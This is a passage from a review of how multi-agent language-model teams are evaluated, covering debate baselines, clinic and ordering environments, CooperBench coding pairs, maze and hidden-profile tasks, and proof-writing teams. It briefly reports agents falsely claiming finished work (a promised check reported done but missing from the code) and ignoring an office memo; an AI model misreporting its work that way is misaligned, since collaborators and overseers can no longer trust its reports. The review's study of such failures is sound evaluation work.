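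Both floors are legitimate. Comparing the debate with the vote shows whether discussion improved on what these agents would have answered without it, and comparing it with guessing shows whether the result is any use. Another control casts doubt on the improvement. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the agents' messages with messages about other questions, accuracy was 24.8%, higher than in the real debate. The replacement debates used 48% more tokens, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no sign that the content of the real messages helped.

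Normalised scores also become unstable when the floor and the ceiling are close together, and the evaluator should then report the raw scores instead.

### The clinic, where silence worked better

In another of the *Worse Together* environments, urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic. An agent succeeds if it books the urgent patient in time and anyone who loses an appointment gets a new one. The coordinator takes every call, while in a team each caller has a separate agent, so teams have 17 to 52 agents.

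In half the scenarios, the facts arrive in separate calls. Dennis, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, calls to move next week's blood test. His daughter calls a different agent about an inhaler and mentions that a dentist has put Dennis on an antibiotic. According to Dennis's chart, he needs a test on the day he starts any drug that interacts with warfarin, but neither call sounds urgent by itself.

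Silent Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for talking teams, a difference of 11.5 points. Silent Qwen teams also did better, by 4.4 points, while silent GPT-5.6-terra teams did 3.2 points worse. All agents, including those on silent teams, could read and write notes on patients' records. Talking may lower success because sending a message ends the agent's turn, so an agent that consults a colleague before booking leaves its patient without a slot in the meantime. Paliskara and colleagues did not test whether this explains the difference.

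They did test better instructions. The most successful set told agents not to refer urgent patients to anything other than a same-day visit, to act on information about a patient even if it came from someone else's call, and to book before ending the call.

| Model | Team | Team with instructions | Coordinator without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 70.5% | 95.3% | 84.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

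The 70.5% does not show that Opus 5 agents lack the ability to coordinate, since the same model did far better with a few extra paragraphs of text. Most of the patients it missed ended up with an appointment on a later day, because the agents tended not to move routine visits. In 80% of the misses in the scenarios with scattered facts, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Opus 5's scores were within two points of one another under the three sets of instructions tested, all of which included the stricter booking rule.

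The instructions don't fully excuse the agents, though, because an office memo had already told every agent to move a routine booking when a sicker patient needed the slot, and they didn't follow it. Sonnet 5 also had more trouble with information. When it missed cases with scattered facts, at least one agent had held all the facts at some point in only 47% of them. The instruction to act on other people's calls helped it noticeably.

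The table doesn't show that teams are better than coordinators either, since the coordinator never got the new instructions. The original comparison favoured the coordinator, because the researchers had screened the clinic scenarios during development to make sure that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80%, which selects for tasks that suit a coordinator.

Instructions differed in the budget scenarios too. Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised scores at every team size. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight. But every lead's instructions warned against giving each team an equal share, while the coordinator's request ended with "Do your best for everyone".

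### When telling agents the rules is not enough

In the third environment, personal assistants place a group food order or book a trip. One user makes a specific request, such as having only side dishes so that the others can eat properly, and the score is how often the final order respects it. Opus 5 coordinators respected the request 88% of the time, compared with 44% for teams of assistants that talked to each other. House rules against checking out early and changing other people's items raised the teams' score to only 58%.

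Much of the trouble came from message timing. Across four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of completed runs, but in only 47% to 67% was the request in its context when it ordered. A message is not delivered until the recipient's current turn ends, and by then the agent may have already placed the order.

The researchers then changed the software to block checkout while the agent had unread messages, and reran team runs that had failed. With Opus 5, the team respected the request in 73.1% of reruns with this change and 45.5% of reruns without it, so the estimated improvement is about 28 percentage points. Testing a remedy on failed runs requires this control because some of those runs failed by bad luck and can succeed when repeated unchanged.

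In the last environment, four agents try to get code changes approved before a release deadline, with too little capacity to test all the changes. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could talk to each other delivered 81% of the best possible value, while coordinators delivered 92%. The coordinator did better in every scenario, though there were only three. The teams had different problems across the four environments, which can't all be explained by one missing ability or fixed by one remedy.

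### Equal computing cost

Two formations can have the same work and still use very different amounts of computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources to record:

- tokens spent on reasoning;
- total tokens, including everything the agents read;
- money;
- time;
- the number of independent attempts;
- calls to outside tools.

Evaluators can rarely make all six equal, but an unequal comparison can still be conclusive. If a team beats a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resources, the team has a real advantage over that baseline. If a baseline does at least as well as the team while using no more of those resources, the team has no such advantage. If the team wins but used more of them, the comparison is inconclusive.

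For a debate, the formula below gives the number of independent answers that would cost as many tokens. With K agents and T rounds, where each agent reads the others' latest answers, it is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the share of one answer's total tokens that the model writes, as opposed to reads. Five agents debating for three rounds with r = 0.2 cost as much as 15 + 8 = 23 independent answers. A majority vote among five, the usual control, is therefore far cheaper than the debate. It can still rule out a gain if it wins, but a debate that beats it has not proved much.

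Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 cases across nine published studies where a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a baseline that sampled several answers. In 53 of these cases, the team did not beat that baseline. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of teams, so the proportion may be lower in other studies.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well at equal cost. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, call the right answer Y, everything the single agent can see C, and the messages a team makes out of it M. Since the messages contain nothing that was not in C,

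I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information. The messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. This holds only for an agent that makes full use of what it sees, and models often overlook things in a long or cluttered context. A team that divides up the text may then do better.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that take several steps of reasoning, using Qwen3, a DeepSeek model and two Gemini 2.5 models. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team 38.0%. Teams were ahead at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Single agents and teams given the same token budget did not always use the same amount. A single Gemini agent's visible thinking levelled off well below the limit, while a team showed more because it made several calls. Evaluators should therefore measure the tokens each side uses as well as setting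 equal budgets.

*Worse Together* set no token limits for individual agents. Running Opus 5 peer-to-peer teams once through MAMUBench took about 3.4 billion tokens, out of 5.4 billion for all formations. The coordinators thus did better with fewer tokens, which strengthens the case against the peer-to-peer teams. The 23 points that teams recovered by talking are harder to interpret, because the talking teams probably also did more thinking. A silent team with extra turns to reconsider its plans would be a better control.

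### Searching the same code

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. It reports that a team of 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview, with a shared forum, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents running the same model found 21 using 6.5 million. The team therefore found 9.9 flaws per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the independent agents.

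But the independent agents were told to search only each project's core directories, while the team could search anywhere. About half of the team's finds were outside the core. Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The match is loose, since half of the team's 266 flaws over its full 27 million tokens would still be about 4.9 per million. Either way, most of the apparent advantage came from where the agents were allowed to search. Running independent agents with the same freedom would show whether the forum made any difference.

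Both searches found the same 12 flaws, but the team missed nine others that the independent agents found. Someone who wants to fix as many flaws as possible may do better to run both searches than to choose the winner.

### What a team costs

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 2026), by the AI-testing company Vals AI, includes prices in its comparison of single agents and agent teams. GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications, both alone and as a lead agent with up to five helpers. The score is the share of tests that the finished applications passed. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons.

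| Model and effort | Score alone | Score as a team | Cost alone | Cost as a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 |

Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much per application as single agents, mainly because every helper rereads its own copy of the specification and its notes on each call. The only statistically significant gain was 7.3 points, for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. Each setup ran only once.

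Even that gain doesn't show that teamwork was the best use of the money. Raising a single Sol agent from medium to maximum effort added 11.4 points for $3.60. If the score rose linearly with spending, a single agent costing $3.07 would get about 83.5%, close to the team's 84.9%. Vals AI did not run a single agent at that price, so that estimate is only a guess. Some users may care more about time than cost. The medium-effort team took 12 minutes, while the maximum-effort single agent took 38. The Opus 5.5 team was slower than the single agent at both settings, and it took almost three hours at maximum effort.

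## Testing teams on shared tasks with a checkable result

Programming is a convenient test of teamwork because a program either passes its tests or fails them, regardless of what the programmers wrote to each other. *CooperBench*, released in January 2026 by researchers at Stanford University and the software company SAP, has 652 tasks in which two coding agents each add a feature to the same open-source software. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, but they tend to affect the same part of the code. In 77% of the tasks, the researchers' own solutions for the two features conflict.

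Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the code. It can take up to 100 actions, including sending messages, which appear in the partner's next prompt. When both agents have finished, a program merges their changes into one version. It first uses git's merge function (git is the standard tool for tracking changes to code). If the result doesn't pass, the program keeps both agents' lines wherever they conflict, and if that fails too, a small language model resolves trivial conflicts. A pair succeeds only if the merged version passes the tests for both features.

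As a comparison, a single agent gets both features, much like the coordinator in *Worse Together*.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Share of the solo rate kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 73% |

The two strongest models solved only a little over half as many tasks in pairs as they did alone, even though a pair could take up to twice as many actions as a single agent. The last column makes weak models look better than they are. Qwen3-30B kept the largest share of its solo rate, but it solved only 41 tasks alone, so it had few successes to lose.

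### One task from messages to merge

One of the tasks uses Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. Its `groupby` function collects items that share a value, such as all the users in one city. Agent 1 had to add a `case_sensitive` option, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. This option had to be off by default, to match Jinja's sorting function. Agent 2 had to add a `reverse` option, which puts the groups in descending order. Both agents therefore had to edit the same few lines, where the function lists its options.

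The two agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words. Agent 1 announced that it would edit lines 1161 to 1230. Agent 2 replied that it would wait for Agent 1 to finish, although it had no way to see Agent 1's copy of the code. Agent 1 then told it exactly where to insert `reverse`. To avoid a merge conflict, Agent 2 put both options into its own version and reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. Agent 1 had said that the default should be off, but neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the pair failed.

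*CooperBench* describes this as good coordination about where to edit and poor coordination about what the code should do. With only git's ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. With the two repair steps, the rate was 27.9% with or without messages. These scores fit that description, because messages mostly helped agents avoid conflicts from editing the same lines, and the merging program could fix many of those conflicts by itself. Whether messages appear to help GPT-5 therefore depends on whether the evaluator repairs merge conflicts.

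Some kinds of message were associated with fewer conflicts. Pairs that started with a plan had merge conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Nobody assigned pairs to plan, so this doesn't prove that planning caused the difference. But the pattern held at seven of eight levels of task difficulty.

The researchers also read 50 failed runs and assigned each one a cause:

- Wrong expectations (42%): an agent had heard its partner's plan but acted as if the partner's code would not be there.
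- Broken commitments (32%): an agent did not do what it had promised. In one run, an agent promised a check at lines 100 to 104 and reported it done, but the merged code did not contain it.
- Poor communication (26%): in one run, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

These shares are rough, because the top two causes differ by only five runs and many failures could fit more than one category. In the Jinja task, for example, Agent 2 ignored something it had been told, but Agent 1 also failed to correct a plainly wrong report. Single agents also failed more than half the tasks, so some of the 50 pairs might have failed even with perfect coordination.

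### Newer models on the same tasks

In May 2026, the benchmark's website published results for GPT-5.5 (CooperBench, 2026). One agent had a 56% success rate, compared with 51% for two equal partners who could copy each other's code through git. A team with a lead agent, a shared task list and shared notes reached 61%. The lead wrote one feature, then combined it with the other agent's work and tested the result.

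The gap between one agent and two agents without a lead shrank from about 20 points with GPT-5 to 5 with GPT-5.5. Part of the improvement may come from the newer agent program and the access to git, which the January pairs did not have. Git also caused a new problem, in which both agents submitted identical code. This happened in 32% of pairs, and the report describes cases in which the agents had copied each other until only one feature was left. Teams with a lead failed mostly because the combined code would not load, so no tests could run. With a different agent program, CooperBench (2026) found only a two-point difference between the team with a lead and a single agent on 50 tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

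At least one newer model still did worse with a partner than alone. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, compared three arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 pairs of features. (This is a different Du from the one who developed multi-agent debate.) One agent working alone succeeded on 26 pairs, and two equal partners succeeded on 13. Two partners using Relic, a system that turns rules the agents agree on into checks the software enforces, succeeded on 28.

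More messages do not seem to help much. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gave pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents 50 contradictory coding tasks from another benchmark. Letting the agents message each other changed each reported pass rate by at most six percentage points, or three tasks.

Changing the order of work had a much larger effect. *Claim Plane* (2026) tested this on *CooperBench* tasks with and without known conflicts. On the tasks with conflicts, agents working at the same time passed 3 of 45 runs, while agents working one after the other passed 27. On the tasks without conflicts, both arrangements passed 18 of 45. The extra failures therefore came from editing the same code simultaneously, not simply from having two agents.

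CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) found something similar with GPT-5.5 on 14 closely connected pairs of features. Two arrangements in which agents worked simultaneously solved two and three pairs, while a single agent and a sequence of agents each solved five. The sequence failed most often because the later agent broke the earlier agent's feature. The researchers then had each agent leave a small test program for its feature and told later agents to keep it passing, which raised the score from five to eight. On a second set of 14 pairs, where no agent had been breaking earlier work, this lowered the score from nine to eight. These are single runs on very few tasks, so the exact numbers could easily change.

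Someone who only wants working software should probably have agents take turns on conflicting features. But an agent that starts from its partner's finished code doesn't need to predict what the partner will do, so a test with turn-taking measures much less of the agents' ability to coordinate.

### Faults in the tests

Automatic tests are reliable only to the extent that they match the instructions. Du and colleagues audited *CooperBench* and found faulty or unclear requirements in 183 of the 652 pairs. In one task, an option is named `compress` in the instructions but `compression` in the tests, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Another test accepts only the exact error message "Editing failed", which isn't in the instructions. Because the same feature can appear in several pairs, one faulty feature can spoil up to 11 of them.

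| System | All pairs with a Relic result | After removing the 183 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal partners, GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 59.1% |
| One agent, GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 66.3% |
| Team with a lead, GPT-5.5 | 63.5% | 74.4% |
| Relic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.0% | 79.1% |

The three GPT-5.5 arrangements rank the same in both columns, so the faulty tests do not explain why equal partners do worse than one agent. But removing the pairs moves Relic from just behind the team with a lead agent to nearly five points ahead. The auditors built Relic and did the audit while it was running the benchmark, and Relic had passed only 21 of the pairs they removed. Many of the faults are obvious, but an audit by people with no system on the benchmark would be more convincing. The comparison also uses different models, so even a fair set of tasks couldn't show how much of Relic's advantage comes from its rules.

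### Half a map each

Software tests measure teamwork and programming skill at the same time. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) used a much simpler task to separate the two. Two agents have to find a path through a maze on a six-by-six grid. Each gets a copy of the map with about half the squares hidden, and together the two copies show the whole maze. The agents must agree on every move. They can describe the map in any way they like, and have up to 50 turns.

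Another model, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and extracts the moves the agents agreed on. A program then checks the route against the real maze, trying many ways of reading the coordinates so that an unusual notation does not count as a mistake. If a is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and b is the distance still left from the last valid position, then

score = (a − b) / a.

A pair that stops two moves short on an eight-move path scores 0.75. The score is negative if the pair ends further from the goal than it started.

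Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on mazes in three conditions: one agent with the full map, one agent with both half-maps, and two copies of the same model with half a map each. The second condition is a control that shows whether a model can combine the halves when it doesn't have to communicate with a partner. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two half-maps than with a full one. Nearly all of them did significantly worse in pairs than alone, including some that solved the mazes almost perfectly by themselves. Small models trained to imitate larger ones, such as GPT-5-nano, had especially large drops.

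In one conversation, two Grok-3 agents misunderstood each other because one gave positions as row and column and the other read them as column and row. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order, so the agents could agree on both and still have different squares in mind for positions in between.

Speaking order made a large difference when the partners were different models. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In its opening messages, o3 defined the coordinates, gave the starting position and asked for the missing squares. When it spoke second, it tended to copy its partner's looser style and plan only a step or so ahead.

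To test this further, the researchers let o3 write only the opening message and then replaced it with the weaker model. Scores still rose substantially, even though o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote the message and so could not have included the solution. The later o3 joined a conversation between weak models, the less it helped. An evaluator who tests each mixed pair in only one order could therefore seriously misjudge the pair.

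The mazes also have weaknesses. Single agents could review their solution, while pairs had to agree on each move as they went, so the two tests differ in more than the need to communicate. Cohere's command-a model sometimes wrote the phrase that ends the game before the pair had reached the goal, which has more to do with following instructions than with teamwork. The grading model seems less of a concern, because the researchers repeated the grading with two other models and found no significant bias, although the grader missed at least one unusual notation. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

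### Saying how sure you are

Agents with half a map each could exchange only their preferred moves, or they could also report how likely they think each move is to be right. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show why reporting probabilities can be better. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, have to answer yes or no. Alice's first piece of evidence makes "yes" 70% likely. Bob has a fact that would change this to either 85% or 55%, and here it is 55%. If Bob only says "yes", Alice can't tell which it was. If he says "55%", Alice can combine that with a second fact of her own, which lowers the probability to 45%, and correctly switch to "no". In the paper's version of this problem, agents that exchange only answers choose wrongly a quarter of the time, however carefully they reason.

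As with stated confidence in a debate, sharing probabilities helps only if they are calibrated, meaning they match how often the agent is right. When Shi and colleagues had language models state probabilities in the maze task, the results were often no better than with moves alone. Correcting the models' biases before passing the numbers on consistently improved results. Some of what looks like poor teamwork in the mazes may therefore come from agents not knowing how reliable their own judgements are.

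### Scoring coordination separately

A maze takes a few minutes and has a single joint task. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a longer test called ALEM. Agents explore a survival game with nine levels, where they gather materials, make tools, trade and fight. Some jobs require several agents to act on the same target at the same moment. Others are handovers, where one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a short time.

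Each agent also has a speciality. It always succeeds at jobs of that kind, while other agents succeed with probability 1 − α. The value of α is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, so on the hardest setting a non-specialist succeeds one time in ten. Raising α also shortens the handovers and makes more jobs require the whole team, but leaves the map unchanged.

ALEM gives one score for ordinary achievements and another for achievements that need coordination. Both are percentages of the maximum possible reward. Of the 13 models tested, these two had the highest totals on the hardest setting:

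| Model and score | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | 18.1% | 15.1% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coordination | 18.0% | 23.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 14.1% | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4, coordination | 7.0% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 was not far behind Gemini at ordinary tasks but earned only a quarter as much coordination reward. The much smaller Gemma-4-26B coordinated significantly better than GPT-5.4 on that setting. Counting friendly acts would have been misleading, because GPT-5.4 agents traded with one another an average of 49 times per run, compared with only 29 for Gemini agents.

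Separate scores also matter for mixed teams. Teams of different models earned more ordinary reward than single-model teams but less coordination reward, and a single total could have hidden the lower coordination reward.

The maximum reward is very hard to reach, so the low percentages don't mean that the models are hopeless at the game. Reinforcement learning agents trained in ALEM for a billion steps earned 17.6% of the coordination reward on the hardest setting, about the same as Gemini, which had no training in ALEM. A team of three of the researchers played one session on that setting and got 22.1% of the total reward after only 455 of the 10,000 available steps, compared with Gemini's 15.4%. This is a rough sign that higher scores are possible, but it doesn't measure ordinary human ability because the researchers knew the game well.

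Gemini's coordination score did not fall steadily as the game got harder, and neither did most other models' scores, so something other than the difficulty setting must be limiting them. Perhaps agents have to find and reach a joint job before they can fail at it, in which case the coordination score still depends partly on ordinary skill. The score also depends on what the prompt explains. Gemma-4-31B earned 8.8% of the coordination reward with the coordination rules and hints about particular jobs, but only 0.7% with just the rules of the underlying game.

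### Avoiding conflict by working apart

Anthropic tested coordination in much larger teams in August 2026. It asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for the web browser. Every agent had its own computer and access to a forum and a shared code repository. Each group ran for 12 hours on one of five Claude models.

The researchers measured the share of pull requests that the agents merged. A pull request is a proposal to add a set of changes to the main version of the code. They also measured code sharing, which is how far an agent worked on files that other agents had written parts of. If w_f is the share of file f that an agent wrote, its code sharing is

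Σ w_f (1 − w_f) / Σ w_f,

summed over all files. For example, an agent that wrote all of one file and 20% of another gets (1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 1.2 = 0.13. An agent that never touched a shared file gets 0.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, many of which conflicted with one another until the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but they had few conflicts because they hardly worked together. The typical agent in those groups had written nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also sharing code to a relatively high degree.

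The merge rate alone would have made Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview look like good collaborators. Code sharing alone can also mislead, because it goes up when agents keep rewriting one another's work. Low sharing isn't necessarily a fault. Human programmers often divide a project into separate parts to avoid interfering with each other, and this works well if the parts fit together.

The finished game shows whether the parts fit together, and all the games were bad. They ran at speeds unsuitable for people and had incomprehensible controls. Telling agents which teams to form, or putting one in charge as chief executive, made little difference. Even Sonnet 5's games were poor, so the two measures together give some information about how the agents worked but not about whether the work was any good. Anthropic attributes the poor quality to the models' taste, so better coordination might not have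 made the games good.

### Teams that wrote proofs

Other large teams have succeeded at far harder work. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by the company's staff took 24 days to write a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for which the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

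These teams had a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. With a checker, an agent does not have to trust a partner who says that a step is finished. In *CooperBench*, one agent promised to add a check and reported it as done when it was missing, which a checker would have revealed immediately. Other agents can also build on a verified result without going through it again. Fantasy games have no such test, so an agent can add to one for hours without finding out that it is making the game worse.

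Experiments on other tasks suggest that checks like this matter a great deal. In Park and colleagues' work on shared progress, teams lost their advantage when they had no reliable score along the way. The small test programs in *CooperAgents* helped when later agents had been breaking earlier work. Du and colleagues gave newly created agents a set of working rules from an earlier software team. The new agents passed 25.4% of tests without the rules, 34.6% when they could read them and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. The gain from enforcement is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 15.6 points), but it suggests that enforcing a rule can help more than only stating it.

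The work was probably easier to divide, too. Both theorems already had human proofs, which consist of many smaller results with precise statements. Once the team has agreed on a result's statement, one agent can prove it while another uses it, and neither has to follow the other's progress. The Jinja agents, by contrast, had to work out for themselves what their shared function should look like. The human proofs still needed some repair, because they contained errors, most of them minor, which Axiom Math's agents found.

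The role of human direction is the hardest to judge. A checker confirms that a proof follows from its definitions, but it can't verify that the definitions express what mathematicians mean, so people still have to check the statements. One researcher can't have followed dozens of agents step by step for 11 days, so the agents probably handled most of the everyday coordination. But a few good decisions by the researcher about how to divide the work, or which approach to abandon, could have saved the agents days.

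A finished proof doesn't show how much the researcher, the ready-made list of intermediate results, and access to the checker before the end each contributed. To find out, an evaluator could give the same agents a smaller theorem and remove one of these three aids at a time. Running a single agent with the same total number of tokens would show whether the task needed a team or whether the team only finished it sooner.

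## Testing whether agents share and weigh what each of them knows

In the maze test, each agent could see that part of its map was missing, so it knew to ask. Group members often have no such sign that a colleague knows something they don't. Psychologists study this problem with the hidden profile, a group decision in which the facts everyone holds favour a wrong option and facts held by single members favour the right one. Stasser and Titus introduced the method in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985).

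### Why discussion fails

Suppose four agents have to choose between two conference venues, the Grand and the Mill. They all know that the Grand has a large hall, good food and a station nearby. Each agent also knows one advantage of the Mill that the others don't. One knows that it is cheaper, another that it is quieter, another that it has free parking, and the last that it has step-free access. All seven facts matter equally.

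| | Points for the Grand | Points for the Mill |
|---|---|---|
| What each agent knows | 3 | 1 |
| What the group knows | 3 | 4 |

Every agent initially prefers the Grand, so without discussion they would all vote for the wrong option. The group has to share all four facts about the Mill to choose correctly, because an agent that knows only three of them sees a tie between the two options.

Stasser and Titus argue that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each agent mentions each fact it knows with probability 1/2, a given fact about the Grand comes up with probability 1 − (1/2)⁴ ≈ 94%, and a given fact about the Mill with probability 50%. The chance that all four facts about the Mill come up is (1/2)⁴ ≈ 6%. People also tend to recall and argue for whatever supports their current preference, so an agent that favours the Grand may never mention the Mill's parking.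 *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* points out that groups also repeat shared arguments more often, which can make those arguments seem stronger than they are.

In the 1985 experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four of each. When every student read everything, 83% of groups chose the best candidate, compared with 18% when each student saw only two of that candidate's good points, even though the researchers had warned everyone that their information might differ. In one version, support for the leading rival rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards. Lu and colleagues' 2012 review of 65 such studies, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups were eight times less likely to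 reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts.

The ground truth in these tests is the option that the full set of facts favours. Stasser and Titus call it "best" only in that sense, since a real election has no provably correct winner. The ceiling is the score of a single agent that has all the facts. An evaluator has to measure it because it can be well below 100%. In Stasser and Titus's study, only 67% of the students who read all the facts preferred the best candidate before talking to their group.

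### Results from groups of language models

In August 2026, Anthropic published results from 400 episodes per model in which groups of four agents discussed and voted on two-option decisions about hiring, investments and property. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups of other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. If a 2–2 tie counts as a failure, four agents voting at random would succeed 5/16 ≈ 31% of the time, so Mythos 5's margin over random voting accounts for most of its lead over the other models. Anthropic does not report how often agents stated their private facts, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5 agents shared more or listened better.

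*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles. After discussion, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%. The researchers then changed how agents discussed 18 of the tasks.

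| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With an extra agent that summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the structured version, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarises the evidence before voting. The last row shows that both models could use the facts once somebody had stated them, so the main problem was getting agents to state them. The improvements may be smaller on typical tasks, because ordinary discussion did unusually badly on these 18. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% on the full benchmark.

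Part of the failure may come from the prompt, which told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences and did not mention that others might have different facts. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their facts might differ raised their score from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. A single agent with all the facts scored 73.3%, so better instructions closed only part of the gap.

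### Comparing models with people

Li and colleagues also gave those three tasks to groups of four people.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

With the first column as the floor and the last as the ceiling, people have a normalised score of (38.5 − 12.5) / (60.4 − 12.5) = 0.54, and GPT-4.1 has 0.31. People therefore gained more from talking, although they were worse at the decision itself. The difference is uncertain because the study had only 24 human groups.

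An LLM facilitator can help groups of people make better decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three people choose among three job candidates in an online chat. Without help, 32.6% of groups agreed on the best candidate. The figure was 56.5% for groups with a GPT-5 facilitator, which summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned early agreement. The facilitator did not know the candidates' ratings, so it could not simply give the group the answer.

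More sharing does not fully explain the improvement. Unaided groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3, and groups in which each person had a private facilitator mentioned 1.9, not significantly more than unaided groups. Yet the two kinds of facilitator led to the right choice equally often.

Final scores alone also can't show whether agents discuss things as people do, because models and people can reach similar results in different ways. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats about a logic puzzle with chats between small open models. The models followed majorities more often, settled sooner and were less likely to bring up an idea that only one member had started with. But the group's final average score was lower than its best member's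 starting score in 48% of the human groups and in 22% to 41% of the model groups, depending on the models used.

### When the private facts mislead

A group could pass every classic hidden profile by trusting whatever only one member knows. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, CrossProfile, to expose this shortcut. It keeps the facts the same but changes who holds them, so the misleading facts are sometimes the ones only one member knows.

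The researchers scripted discussions in which agents stated every fact, then had a program condense each discussion into short notes for a model that made the final decision. One program kept the facts that the fewest agents had stated. With two small models, this rule led to the right answer 90% to 97% of the time when the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, but only 18% to 40% of the time when the reverse was true. Averaged over all the arrangements, the rule was no better than keeping facts at random. A test of whether agents weigh evidence well should therefore include both arrangements.

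A model can have all the facts and still weigh them badly, as the missed patients in the clinic test also showed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 72.8% of the classic cases right when its notes listed every fact along with the agents that had stated it, and 97.2% when the researchers removed the agents' names. The model had apparently treated a fact from four agents as stronger evidence, although the researchers had given all four the same fact. In the venue example, this would be like counting the Grand's station four times.

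In unscripted discussions of the HiddenBench tasks, groups of agents running the same model voted correctly only 24.6% of the time, compared with 89.7% for the model when it had all the facts. Agents stated private facts in full in just 1.7% of cases, according to a text search, and better notes cannot recover facts that nobody mentioned. The search probably missed some paraphrases, but a model that read the whole discussion also did worse than one that read none of it (25.6% against 35.9%).

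### One scout lies

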